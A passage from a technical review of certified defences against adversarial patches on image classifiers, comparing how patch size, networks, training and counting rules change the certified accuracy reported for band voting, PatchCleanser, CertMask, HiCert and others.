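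Band widths seem to have shrunk in proportion to image width. Levine and Feizi used 25-pixel bands on 299-pixel ImageNet images, while later work at 224 pixels often uses 19-pixel bands. Both are about 8% of the image's width. A patch therefore touches 66 of 299 bands at the larger size and 50 of 224 at the smaller, which is about 22% in both cases. The move to 224 pixels thus kept the task about equally hard for band voting.

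The origin of the 1% and 3% sizes is less clear. Xiang and colleagues cite four earlier papers for the sizes in their PatchCleanser tests. Chiang and colleagues certified nothing on ImageNet, and the papers on band voting and BagCert used only 2% there, so the fourth paper, PatchGuard, is the likely source. The only BagCert scores at 1% and 3% are those its developers sent privately to Xiang and colleagues.

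By 2023, evaluations often used only patches covering 2% of the image. In their main tests of PatchCURE, Xiang and colleagues use a single 32-by-32-pixel patch and call this "a popular evaluation setting used in most existing works".

Because the patch sizes have stayed fixed, six years of results can be compared. But none of these papers derives its size from what an attacker could do. The attack by Karmon and colleagues is a reason for defences to withstand patches covering at least 2% of the image, but larger ones matter too, since a universal patch of the kind Brown and colleagues made needs about 10% of the image to work reliably.

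### What resizing changes

ImageNet photographs vary in size and shape, so every evaluation first converts them to the network's input size. Metzen and Yatsura resize each photograph so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then crop a 224-by-224 square from the centre. They place the patch on this square.

Resizing turns a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels into one of about 341 by 256, and the crop keeps 57% of that. A 32-pixel patch, which covers 2% of the crop, corresponds to a square about 47 pixels wide in the original photograph, or 1.2% of its area. In a phone picture of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, the same patch would be 375 pixels wide. The higher resolution helps neither the attacker nor the defender, because resizing shrinks the patch along with the rest of the picture.

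A real sticker is in the scene before the image is resized and cropped. The crop removes the sticker if it lies outside the central square. Otherwise, shrinking the image usually blends neighbouring pixels, so the sticker can slightly change pixels just beyond its edge. The proofs assume that every pixel outside the patch is unchanged, so a defender who measures a sticker as 32 pixels wide should declare a slightly larger size.

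Early defences used CIFAR-10 images at 32 by 32 pixels, while PatchCleanser, PatchCURE and CertMask enlarge them to 224 by 224. Xiang and colleagues say they do this for better classification. Enlarging adds no detail, but it lets them start from large networks already trained on ImageNet. Their undefended transformer labels 99.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 89% for the largest network design that Chiang and colleagues used. Part of the improvement on CIFAR-10 since 2020 therefore comes from better image recognition in general.

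When a 32-by-32 image is enlarged to 224 by 224, each original pixel becomes a 7-by-7 block. A 5-by-5 patch becomes 35 by 35 and still covers 2.4% of the image, but the attacker has more options. The patch has 784 possible positions and 75 colour values on the original image, compared with 36,100 positions and 3,675 values on the enlarged one. The attacker can therefore draw finer patterns and place the patch where it doesn't line up with the original pixel grid.

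In another respect the enlarged setting is easier to defend. PatchCleanser and CertMask enlarge images with bicubic interpolation, which computes each new pixel from a 4-by-4 block of old ones. If an attacker changes a 5-by-5 block in the original image, enlarging the image spreads the change over a square up to about 55 pixels wide, or 6% of the enlarged image. A certificate for 35-by-35-pixel patches on the enlarged image does not cover this attack, although both patches are described as 2.4% of the image.

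In the main CIFAR-10 test of PatchCURE, Xiang and colleagues enlarge the images to 224 by 224 pixels but keep the 32-by-32 patch used for ImageNet, which covers 2.0% of the image. On the original image, this patch would be a square about 4.6 pixels wide, a little smaller than the usual 5 pixels.

For ImageNet, a resolution of 224 pixels was chosen so that the speeds of different defences could be compared fairly. Some networks take larger inputs, which need a larger patch to cover the same share of the image. *PatchDEMUX* used patches about 54 pixels wide in its tests at 384 pixels, where a 32-pixel patch would have covered only 0.7% of the image.

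### Which papers test a range of sizes

Several papers go beyond the conventional sizes in a secondary experiment:

| Defence | Dataset and input size | Patch sides tested | Area of the largest patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band voting | CIFAR-10 at 32 | up to 9 | 7.9% |
| BagCert | CIFAR-10 at 32 | up to 10 | 9.8% |
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet at 224 | 32 to 192 | 73% |
| PatchCURE | ImageNet at 224 | up to 192 | 73% |
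| CostCert | ImageNet at 224 | 16 to 112 | 25% |
| HiCert | ImageNet at 224 | 16 to 112 | 25% |

Zhou and colleagues test CostCert with patches whose sides increase in steps of 16 pixels. The largest patch has seven times the side length and 49 times the area of the smallest, so the patches range from 0.5% to 25% of the image. The usual set of 1%, 2% and 3% covers only a threefold range of areas. Lyu and colleagues use the usual set for CertMask's main comparison, even though their paper is from the same year as CostCert and HiCert.

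The computation needed to test another patch size depends on the method. Band voting only requires recounting the votes already collected. PatchCleanser requires a new set of masks and up to 666 more predictions per image, but no new training, so there is little practical obstacle to testing a range of sizes.

Metzen and Yatsura considered it undesirable to fix the patch size before training, and trained BagCert for a whole range. Suppose that the correct label leads its closest rival by $L$ votes. By the simple counting rule, the image is safe from any patch that touches fewer than $L/2$ votes. If patches can touch anything from 0 to $R$ votes, with every number equally likely, then the share of patch sizes without a guarantee is

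$$1 - \frac{\min(L,\,2R)}{2R}.$$

Training lowers this share by increasing the lead, but does not reward increases beyond $2R$. On CIFAR-10, a single network trained this way came close to the best result at every patch size tested. The paper notes that a defender who knows which patch sizes are more likely could give those sizes more weight.

### When the percentage is wrong

Some papers give the wrong figure for the share of an image that a large patch covers, usually because of rounding or a confusion between side length and area. Zhou and colleagues describe a 96-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image as about a quarter of the area, but it covers 18.4%. A patch that covers a quarter is 112 pixels wide, which is the next size in their series.

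This slip could change how a reader judges the older defences. In the same passage, Zhou and colleagues report that PatchGuard could no longer give a useful guarantee at 96 pixels. A reader who remembered "a quarter" and converted it back to pixels would think PatchGuard's guarantees remained useful until patches reached 112 pixels.

Xiang and colleagues describe a 112-pixel patch as half of the image size. It is half the image's width, but a patch covering half the area would be 158 pixels wide. They also say that the patches in their large-patch test cover 2% to 62% of the pixels, but the test includes a 192-pixel patch, which covers 73%. A patch covering 62% would be 176 pixels wide. PatchCURE gives the coverage of the same 192-pixel patch as "up to 70%". These discrepancies matter less than the tenfold error for the smallest patches in PatchMap, because few people will rely on a defence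 against a patch that covers most of the image.

Even when the percentages are correct, two patches listed as 1% of an image can differ in width by a pixel. One per cent of a 224-by-224 image is 502 pixels, so the largest square patch within this limit is 22 by 22. Salman and colleagues used 23 by 23, which is slightly over. Because their bands are spaced 10 pixels apart, the extra pixel raises the number of bands the patch touches from 4 to 5, and the winning label then needs a lead of more than 10 votes instead of more than 8.

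## How does the maximum patch size change which defences look viable?

On a 224-by-224 image, a patch covering 3% of the area is only 17 pixels wider than one covering 1%. That increase still cuts one defence's certified accuracy on ImageNet by three-quarters, but another's by only about a tenth.

The table gives the scores that Xiang and colleagues collected for their tests of PatchCleanser, plus one row from Salman and colleagues for band voting with a transformer. The last column is the score at 3% divided by the score at 1%.

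| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified at 1% | Certified at 2% | Certified at 3% | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet (2020) | 49.5% | 13.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% | 23% |
| Band voting, ResNet-50 (2020) | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% | 63% |
| Band voting with PatchGuard's deletion step (2020) | 43–44% | 19.7% | 15.7% | 12.5% | 63% |
| BagCert (2021) | 45.3% | 27.8% | 22.7% | 18.0% | 65% |
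| PatchGuard (2020) | 54–55% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% | 61% |
| Band voting, ViT-B (2022) | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% | 78% |
| PatchCleanser, ResNet (2021) | 81–82% | 58.4% | 53.0% | 50.0% | 86% |
| PatchCleanser, ResMLP (2021) | 79–80% | 58.4% | 53.8% | 50.7% | 87% |
| PatchCleanser, transformer (2021) | 84% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% | 89% |

The defences in the table rank in the same order at all three patch sizes, from 1% to 3%, but the gaps between them change. PatchCleanser with a transformer certifies twice as many images as PatchGuard at 1% and three times as many at 3%. PatchGuard's lead over BagCert shrinks from 4.5 points to 1.7, so a slightly larger patch might well reverse their order. Clipped BagNet's score is three-quarters of the original band voting's at 1% and little more than a quarter of it at 3%.

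The share a method keeps varies with the model it uses. For band voting, replacing the ResNet with a transformer raises the share from 63% to 78%. The dataset matters at least as much. On ImageNette, which contains ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, the original band voting drops only from 82.3% to 75.7%, keeping 92% of its score. PatchGuard keeps 93% there and Clipped BagNet 62%. This is probably because, with ten distinct classes, the winning class leads the vote by a wide margin on most images, so a somewhat larger patch pushes few of them below the threshold.

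### Where the order reverses

The PatchGuard row combines three different set-ups, one per patch size. Salman and colleagues list what each of them certifies at the other sizes:

| Defence | Certified at 1% | Certified at 2% | Certified at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard set up for 1% | 32.3% | 0% | 0% |
| PatchGuard set up for 2% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| PatchGuard set up for 3% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 19.7% |
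| Band voting, ResNet-50, same system throughout | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |

A defender who set the maximum patch size at 1% of the image would choose PatchGuard, with 32.3% certified accuracy, over band voting, with 17.7%. If the attacker then used a 2% patch, that PatchGuard system's certified accuracy would fall to zero, while band voting would still have 14.0%. The first table applies to a defender who can rebuild the system for each patch size, and the second to one who has to choose before knowing the size.

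Rounding can also reverse the order. To save time, Salman and colleagues tried only every fifth or every tenth band with ViT-B. A patch of width $m$ then touches at most $(m+b-1)/s$ bands, rounded up, where $b$ is the band width and $s$ is the spacing. Their appendix has $s$ in place of $b$ in the numerator, but the scores fit the version with $b$. The 1% patch in these tests is 23 pixels wide, not 22.

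| Band width and spacing | Bands touched at 1%, 2%, 3% | Certified at 1% | Certified at 2% | Certified at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19, every 5th | 9, 10, 12 | 40.6% | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| 37, every 5th | 12, 14, 15 | 41.9% | 36.4% | 33.5% |
| 19, every 10th | 5, 5, 6 | 36.9% | 36.9% | 31.4% |
| 37, every 10th | 6, 7, 8 | 41.3% | 36.1% | 30.8% |

With every fifth band, wide bands do better at 1%, narrow bands at 2%, and wide bands again at 3%. This is because going from 1% to 2% makes the patch touch one more narrow band but two more wide ones, while going from 2% to 3% adds two narrow bands and one wide one. With every tenth band, wide bands lead by 4.4 points at 1% but trail slightly at 2%. Someone who tested only at 2% would pick narrow bands in both cases, but might have picked wide ones after testing a patch nine pixels smaller.

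### The size at which band voting stops working

For larger patches, arithmetic alone is enough to rule band voting out. The winning label needs a lead of more than $2\Delta$ votes, where $\Delta = m+b-1$ is the number of bands a patch can touch. A 224-pixel image has 224 bands, so no lead can exceed 224. A certificate is therefore possible only if

$$2(m+b-1) < 224, \quad\text{that is,}\quad m \le 112-b.$$

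| Band width | Widest patch with any certificate | Patch area |
|---|---|---|
| 19 pixels | 93 pixels | 17% |
| 25 pixels | 87 pixels | 15% |
| 37 pixels | 75 pixels | 11% |

Once the patch is 94, 88 or 76 pixels wide, depending on the band width, the attacker controls half the votes, and even a unanimous vote can't certify the prediction. Wider bands gave better clean accuracy with no real drawback against 2% patches, but they reach this limit at smaller patch sizes.

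Neither refinement from the earlier sections changes the requirement that $\Delta$ be below 112. Metzen and Yatsura's tighter count requires the untouched lead to exceed $\Delta$, and with a unanimous vote that lead is $224-\Delta$. PatchGuard's deletion step can remove two windows of $\Delta$ votes from the correct label, leaving $224-2\Delta$, which must be greater than zero.

Certificates become rare well before this size. With 19-pixel bands and an 80-pixel patch (13% of the image area), the winning class needs a lead of more than 196 votes for a certificate. If only the bands that show part of the object vote for the right label, the object has to span about 180 of the 224 columns.

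Two sets of experiments agree with the calculation. Xiang and colleagues found that the certified accuracy of band voting had fallen to zero by 96 pixels. Clipped BagNet's had too, but the calculation does not apply to it because it doesn't use bands. In their CostCert tests, Zhou and colleagues used ViT-B with 19-pixel bands and increased the patch size in steps of 16 pixels. Certified accuracy under both older proof methods, with and without the deletion step, dropped to zero at 96 pixels, the first size in the series beyond the 93-pixel limit.

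In the same tests, ViT-B labelled all 224 bands correctly for 2,365 of the ImageNet validation images. None of these images has a top-1 certificate at 96 pixels, and neither does the boathouse photograph described earlier, so a better network would not have helped. CostCert, however, keeps the right label in the top two for all 2,365.

The same kind of arithmetic shows how far CostCert can go. After a unanimous vote, the correct label has $224-\Delta$ untouched votes, and the attacker has to lift $k$ rivals to that level with only $\Delta$ votes. The attacker cannot afford it if

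$$k(224-\Delta) > \Delta, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \Delta < \frac{224k}{k+1}.$$

With 19-pixel bands, the widest patch that allows any certificate is 131 pixels for the top two, 168 for the top five and 185 for the top ten.

Real images fall short of a unanimous vote, but the gain is still large. At 96 pixels, CostCert certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of the images, depending on the dataset and on whether the list had five or ten labels. For one photograph of a marmot, every method proves that "marmot" stays in first place at 16 pixels. At 48 pixels, CostCert guarantees that the label stays in the top four, and the older method with deletion guarantees the top seven. The older method without deletion guarantees only that "marmot" is among the 1,000 classes. At 80 pixels, CostCert guarantees the top eleven, and neither older method guarantees anything useful.

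### Why masking fades gradually

PatchCleanser has no comparable cut-off. Its certificate requires the right label under every pair of masks, and a network can in principle give the right label as long as something recognisable remains. Larger patches need larger masks, which hide more of the image. The table applies the earlier mask formula to 36 masks on a 224-by-224 image and gives the certified accuracies that Xiang and colleagues measured with a transformer.

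| Patch side | Patch area | Mask side | Most that two masks can hide | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1% | 55 | 12% | 66.4% |
| 32 | 2% | 64 | 16% | 62.1% |
| 39 | 3% | 69 | 19% | 59.0% |
| 64 | 8% | 90 | 32% | 46.1% |
| 112 | 25% | 130 | 65% | 20.5% |

PatchCleanser's score against 64-pixel patches is higher than that of any non-masking defence in the first table against patches covering 1% of the image. At 112 pixels, where band voting cannot give a top-1 certificate, PatchCleanser still certifies one image in five. Its clean accuracy at that size is above 80%, because classifying an unpatched image correctly requires much less than the right answer under all 666 mask combinations. Masking fails at 192 pixels, where each mask covers 77% of the image and clean accuracy is 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

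Masks grow more slowly than patches. Doubling the patch width from 32 to 64 pixels widens the mask only from 64 to 90 pixels, because a mask has to cover the patch plus the step to the next mask, and that step gets shorter as the patch gets larger. The mask is two and a half times as wide as a patch covering 1% of the image, but only 16% wider than one covering 25%.

This makes PatchCleanser look slightly better than it is in the first table, where it keeps 89%. Part of its stability comes from its coarse grid of masks, which hides much more than necessary at 1%. A finer grid would probably raise the score most for small patches, so the share kept would fall even though the defence had improved. Better training, however, raises the share kept by helping with large masks. In 2023, Saha and colleagues trained a transformer on the hardest masks they could find. It scored 65.6% at 1% and 62.3%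 at 3%, so it kept 95%.

CertMask's certified accuracy falls the least as the patch grows. Lyu and colleagues report 77.6%, 75.5% and 74.0% at the three usual sizes, and about 66.8% with a patch 130 pixels wide. These figures need caution because CertMask's decision rule does not seem to guarantee recovery of the correct label. It uses one round of masks, arranged so that exactly six of them cover any patch. If the predictions on the masked images disagree and some label appears exactly six times, the system returns that label; otherwise it returns the most common one.

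Suppose the six masks over the patch give the correct label. The usual threat model doesn't rule out an attacker who can control the predictions under the other masks. Such an attacker can let one more mask give the correct label and make all the rest agree on a wrong one. The correct label then appears seven times, so the system falls back on the most common label, which is wrong.

CertMask's 75.5% for 2% patches is also very close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues got from one round of masks for detection alone, so its scores are probably safer to read as detection scores. Its comparison with PatchCleanser at large patch sizes is doubtful too. Lyu and colleagues' graph shows PatchCleanser near 0% at 130 pixels, which would be a surprisingly steep fall from the 20.5% that Xiang and colleagues measured at 112 pixels.

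### A limit on every recovery defence

Better networks and finer grids could raise these scores, but not without limit. Take two images, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that belong to different classes and are identical except inside two allowed patch regions, $P_1$ and $P_2$. Build a third image $z$ that copies $x_2$ inside $P_1$ and $x_1$ everywhere else. Then $z$ differs from $x_1$ only inside $P_1$, and from $x_2$ only inside $P_2$. An attacker can therefore reach it from either image with one patch:

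$$z \in \mathbb{A}(x_1) \quad\text{and}\quad z \in \mathbb{A}(x_2).$$

A recovery defence must give $z$ a single label, and that label is wrong for at least one of the two originals, so it cannot have a valid certificate for both. This follows from the definition of the attack set alone, so more training or computation cannot change this.

For example, two photographs of the same street might differ only in whether the sign reads 30 or 80. If one patch can cover the first digit, the attacker can turn either photograph into the other.

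The argument also explains why PatchCleanser needs pairs of masks. The pixels outside any two patches must be enough to determine an image's label. Otherwise, an image of another class could match it on all those pixels and block the certificate. PatchCleanser's requirement is somewhat stricter because its masks are larger than the patch. With 32-pixel patches, two patches hide 4% of the image and two masks hide 16%. With 112-pixel patches, the figures are 50% and 65%, so oversized masks account for relatively little of the loss at that size.

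Band voting looks better than its cut-off suggests. Every band runs the full height of the image, so the guarantee for a square patch also covers a full-height strip of the same width. Two 112-pixel strips cover a whole 224-pixel image, so by the argument above, an attacker with a strip that wide can connect any two images, and no recovery defence could certify images from two different classes. With 19-pixel bands, voting works up to 93 pixels, which is fairly close to that limit. Its main weakness is that it defends against a much stronger attacker than the one in the threat model. Two square patches can't cover a square image unless one of them covers it alone, so no square patch smaller than the full image forces recovery to fail on everything.

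The argument concerns all the images that the system might receive. Two photographs in a test set are unlikely to match exactly outside two small squares, so the argument does not cap certified accuracy on ImageNet at any particular number, and it is hard to say how much the limit lowers a published score.

The limit is weaker for detection. If a single patch can turn $x_1$ into $x_2$, the detector must either raise a false alarm on the untampered $x_2$ or miss the attack on $x_1$. Both images can still be certified if the defender accepts the false alarm. Being able to patch $x_1$ and $x_2$ into the same third image $z$ is no longer a problem, because the detector can raise the alarm on $z$.

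Detection scores therefore fall more slowly. In their HiCert tests, Zhou and colleagues measured a simple rule that raises an alarm when predictions under single masks disagree. On ImageNet, using a network trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, the rule certified 71.7% of images at 16 pixels and about 47% at 112 pixels (65.6% of the 16-pixel score). PatchCleanser's 20.5% at 112 pixels comes from a different network, so the comparison is rough.

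HiCert kept more than 90% of its 82.1% certification rate, so at least 74% of the images had a certificate against a patch covering a quarter of the picture. But HiCert also certifies images on which it raises a false alarm, and at the same alarm setting it raised false alarms on nearly half the correctly labelled images even at 32 pixels. Most of the images it could not certify either showed two objects, so that hiding one left the other as the obvious answer, or showed a single object that the mask made look like something else.

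Guarantees stronger than ordinary recovery hold only for smaller patches. MRCert, the 2026 defence that can certify images that already contain a patch, requires consistent predictions under up to four masks at once. Zhou and colleagues report a main score of 35.1% for such images on ImageNet, with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, or 0.5% of the image area.

### Traffic signs

In ImageNet pictures, an object often fills much of the frame and the network can recognise it from many of its parts, whereas a couple of digits may decide the label of a road sign. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (November 2026), Saxena, Verma and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a collection of cropped photographs of 43 kinds of sign.

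The declared patch covered 2.4% of the image area, which is 5 by 5 pixels for a small convolutional network that takes 32-by-32 images and 20 by 20 for a ResNet-50 that takes 128-by-128 images. PatchCleanser's 36 masks measured 9 by 9 pixels for the small network and 38 by 38 for ResNet-50. With ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified 1.7% of the signs with the small network and 4.8% with ResNet-50, although both networks labelled more than 97% of the clean signs correctly without the defence.

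The masks over the middle of the sign were responsible. When Saxena and colleagues applied one mask at a time, the small network's error rate was about 3% for masks at the border and 50% to 59% for the four central masks. They write that 30, 50 and 80 signs look the same once the digits are hidden. PatchCleanser with this network certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test.

To fix this, they trained with the defence's own masks, placing two of the 36 over every image. Half the time, one of the two came from the central 4-by-4 block of the grid. They did not change the defence itself, so the proof still holds.

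| Network | Training | Clean accuracy with defence | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack, no defence | Accuracy under attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network | with masks | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | with masks | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

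With ordinary training, the defence actually lowered accuracy under attack, because the masks caused more errors than they prevented. (The attack placed patches at random positions and targeted the undefended network, so a stronger one could do more damage.)

The gain of more than 50 points is too large to be due to chance, even though Saxena and colleagues trained each network once and tested on 2,000 of the 12,630 available images. But it does not establish how much their particular training method adds. They call the ordinarily trained version the original PatchCleanser, but Xiang and colleagues had trained their networks with randomly hidden blocks, which gave an even larger gain on photographed house numbers. Saxena and colleagues did not test this older method on signs, and it might account for much of the improvement.

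Training cannot help a network recognise a digit that a mask hides completely, but it can teach the network to use the strokes still visible around the mask. The masks are nearly twice as wide as the patch, so a finer grid, which allows smaller masks, would leave more of the strokes visible. If the patch itself can cover a sign's only distinguishing feature, no recovery defence could reliably identify the sign.

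The ranking of masking and voting defences can also reverse on traffic signs. In the CostCert tests, band voting with ViT-B certified 30.1% of GTSRB signs against a patch of the same relative size, with a clean accuracy of 73.0%. That is far more than PatchCleanser certified with ordinary training, but far less than it certified after training with masks. The networks and resolutions differ, but the gaps are wide. One would not have predicted this from the 2% results on ImageNet, where PatchCleanser was well ahead even without special training.

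### Choosing a limit of 1%, 3% or 25%

When patches are limited to 1% of the image, most of the defences look usable for some purpose, and it becomes reasonable to choose between them by speed. PatchGuard certifies about a third of ImageNet at 44 milliseconds an image, and BagCert more than a quarter at 14 milliseconds, while PatchCleanser certifies two-thirds but takes 672 milliseconds. PatchCURE, which can run almost as fast as an undefended network, has since made PatchGuard and BagCert hard to recommend. Band voting with a transformer certifies 44% and looks like a reasonable middle option, and it doesn't require the defender to fix the patch size in advance.

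At a maximum patch size of 3%, a reader would rule out Clipped BagNet and probably PatchGuard and BagCert, which certify fewer than one image in five. Band voting with a transformer still certifies a third of images. Masking looks close to practical. It certifies 59% of images, or 62% with the better training, and loses almost no clean accuracy. A reader who saw only the 3% results could reasonably think that most of the remaining work was on speed.

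At a maximum patch size of 25%, the same literature suggests that certified recovery hardly works. Band voting certifies no images, and PatchCleanser fails on four out of five. The remaining defences either return a list of several labels or raise an alarm, and many applications can use neither kind of output.

Attackers have mostly needed patches between the last two limits in size. A 10-inch sticker on a stop sign, the smallest that Hingun and colleagues tested, is about 62 pixels wide in a tight 224-pixel crop. Certificates for patches covering 1%, 2% or 3% of the image do not extend to it. PatchCleanser scores 46.1% for a patch of about that size, but on ImageNet photographs rather than signs. A universal patch like Brown and colleagues', at about 10% of the image, would be 71 pixels wide, and band voting with 19-pixel bands would need a lead of more than 178 votes out of 224 to certify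 a prediction against it.

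## When can two certified accuracy figures be compared?

Two defences can be evaluated against the same patch on the same photographs and still have certified accuracies that mean different things. One may guarantee the correct label, while the other guarantees only an alarm. One may also use a much better network, or one trained to handle masked images. In at least one case, the published proof doesn't seem to support the figure.

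### The public leaderboard

Xiang's *A Leaderboard for Certifiable Robustness against Adversarial Patch Attacks* is a public web page that ranks certified defences. Xiang and colleagues announced it in March 2022 alongside the code for PatchCleanser, one of the defences it ranks. Every entry is for image classification on ImageNet, against one square patch that covers 2% of the image and can be anywhere on it. Recovery and detection have separate lists, each sorted by certified accuracy. The newest entries date from October 2023, so HiCert, CertMask and MRCert are missing.

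These are some of the recovery entries:

| Defence | Network | Undefended accuracy | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Size needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, trained on hard masks | ViT-B | 83.0% | 82.4% | 64.9% | yes |
| PatchCleanser, trained with Cutout | ViT-B | 84.8% | 83.9% | 62.1% | yes |
| PatchCleanser, trained on masked images | ResNet-50 | 82.3% | 81.6% | 53.0% | yes |
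| ViP | ViT-L | – | 74.1% | 45.4% | no |
| ECViT | ViT-B | – | 78.6% | 41.7% | no |
| PatchCleanser, ordinary training | ResNet-50 | 82.8% | 81.1% | 41.6% | yes |
| Smoothed ViT | ViT-B | – | 69.3% | 38.3% | no |
| PatchGuard | BagNet-17 | 56.5% | 54.6% | 26.0% | yes |

The rules don't fix the network or its training, and both greatly affect the score. PatchCleanser's score ranges from 41.6% to 64.9% in this table, although its proof and decision rule are the same throughout. With an ordinary ResNet-50, it ranks below ViP and ECViT, which vote over bands and use transformers. When ViP uses every fifth band, it certifies 40.6% of the images with ViT-B and 45.4% with the larger ViT-L.

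A ranking by certified accuracy also does not reflect computation time. In the tests that Xiang and colleagues ran for PatchCleanser, Clipped BagNet took 12 milliseconds per image and the original band voting took 4.7 seconds, almost 400 times as long.

Xiang notes in comments which defences need to know the patch size, but puts both kinds in one list. The best score is 64.9% among defences that need the size and 45.4% among those that don't. Someone who can't predict the patch size should compare only the defences that don't need it, which would put ViP at the top instead of in the middle.

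The column for undefended accuracy is useful for spotting when two defences used the same network. PatchCleanser's developers compared PatchGuard at 26.0% with Clipped BagNet at 7.1%, which makes PatchGuard look almost four times as good. But the leaderboard has two scores for each defence with BagNet-17:

| BagNet-17's undefended accuracy | Clipped BagNet | PatchGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 58.8% | 7.1% | 13.3% |
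| 56.5% | 14.4% | 26.0% |

According to Xiang's comments, PatchGuard's 26.0% comes from a network trained with some of its features masked. There is no such comment for Clipped BagNet's 14.4%, but the undefended accuracy is identical, so that figure almost certainly comes from the same network. With the same network, PatchGuard certifies a little less than twice as many images as Clipped BagNet, and the rest of its apparent lead comes from training.

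The leaderboard also has a few clerical errors, so its figures are worth checking against the original papers. One ViP entry has a certified accuracy of 49.8% but is listed between entries of 40.6% and 38.3% in a sorted list, so the true figure is probably 39.8%. Another row attributes PatchCleanser's 59.4% to a network trained on masked images and tested with 16 masks, whereas the original paper gives that score for 36 masks without such training.

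### One detector, two clean accuracies

On the detection list, Xiang gives 74.6% for both ViP's clean accuracy and its certified accuracy. In their paper on HiCert, Zhou and colleagues give ViP the same certified accuracy but a clean accuracy of 83.7%.

Both clean accuracies are correct. ViP's network labels 83.7% of the clean images correctly, but its detector raises a false alarm on some of these. Xiang counts those images as errors and Zhou and colleagues don't, so Xiang's figure is 9.1 percentage points lower. This means ViP raises a false alarm on about one in nine of the images it labels correctly.

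The choice affects how a result looks. Zhou and colleagues present HiCert's narrowing of the gap between clean and certified accuracy, from 9.1 points to 0.1, as an achievement. By Xiang's way of counting, ViP has no gap, and HiCert's clean accuracy at the setting with the 0.1-point gap would be 13.7%, far below its certified accuracy of 82.4%.

Even with one way of counting, a detector can have many scores. Most detectors have an adjustable confidence threshold, and Xiang lists three settings for each. These are the scores for Minority Reports with PatchCleanser's 36 masks and a vision transformer, with false alarms counted as errors:

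| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| Middle | 81.8% | 66.6% |
| High | 84.7% | 32.4% |

A paper could report a certified accuracy anywhere from 32% to 74% for this defence, depending on the setting, so the figure is of little use without the clean accuracy at the same setting.

Figures with the same name can also measure different things. Zhou and colleagues found that the published tables for PatchCensor, another detector that uses masks, used one name for two different measures. Its developers later corrected this in an updated version, from which Zhou and colleagues took their figures.

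### HiCert: more certificates, more alarms

Under the one-mask rule, an image loses its certificate if the prediction under any mask is wrong. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the network classifies a 50 km/h sign correctly when nothing is masked, but as 100 under some masks. An attacker can put a patch in the area that one of those masks hides, and design it so that the network also predicts 100 under every other mask. All the masked predictions then agree on the wrong label, so the defence raises no alarm.

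HiCert uses the network's confidence to close this gap. It raises the alarm if any masked copy of the image gets a different label from the whole image, or if any masked copy gets the same label with a confidence below a threshold $\tau$. A clean image $x$ with correct label $y$ receives a certificate if every wrong answer under a mask has low confidence:

$$\max\{\,c(x_m) : f(x_m) \neq y\,\} < \tau,$$

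where $x_m$ is the image under mask $m$ and $c$ is the network's confidence in its label. If there are no wrong answers, the image passes automatically.

To see why this is enough, suppose an attacker patches a certified image so that it gets a wrong label. Some mask hides the whole patch, and the network's answer under that mask is the same as it was before the attack. If that answer differs from the wrong label, HiCert raises the alarm because of the disagreement. If it matches, its confidence must be below $\tau$, which also triggers the alarm. In the road-sign example, if the network never predicts 100 under a mask with a confidence above 0.6, HiCert with a threshold of 0.8 will always detect the attack.

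The drawback is that many clean images also get a low-confidence answer under some mask. The table shows the effect on ImageNet with 32-by-32 patches on 224-by-224 images (2% of the area), using a transformer that labels 82.5% of the clean images correctly.

| Threshold | Certified accuracy | False alarms on correctly labelled images | Clean accuracy if alarms count as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the one-mask rule) | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
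| 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| 0.6 | 80.0% | 30.9% | 57.0% |
| 0.7 | 81.2% | 37.6% | 51.5% |
| 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |
| 1 (always alarm) | 82.5% | 100% | 0% |

The two ends of the table follow from HiCert's rule. With a threshold of 0, HiCert is the one-mask rule. With a threshold of 1, it raises the alarm on everything and certifies everything, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge is trivial. So certified accuracy alone can't show that HiCert is better than the one-mask rule, since a detector that always raises the alarm is useless but would score higher than either.

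Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 adds 8.6 points of certified accuracy and removes 7.9 points of clean accuracy, counted strictly. Going from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only 4.1 points and removes 19, and the step to 0.9 adds 0.4 points and removes almost 29. Zhou and colleagues use 0.8 for their main comparisons, but 0.5 looks like a better choice for most purposes.

Their argument for accepting more alarms depends on the results for images that don't trigger one. The table below sorts all clean ImageNet images by whether the label is right and whether they trigger an alarm.

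| Share of clean images | One-mask rule | HiCert, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label, no alarm | 69.3% | 42.4% |
| Correct label, alarm | 13.2% | 40.1% |
| Wrong label, alarm | 10.9% | 16.5% |
| Wrong label, no alarm | 6.6% | 1.1% |

When HiCert raises no alarm, the label is right 97.5% of the time, compared with 91.3% for the one-mask rule. This improvement could justify many extra inspections at a checkpoint where staff inspect everything that sets off the alarm. A driverless car with no one to take over would gain little, because the alarm would go off for more than half of its images.

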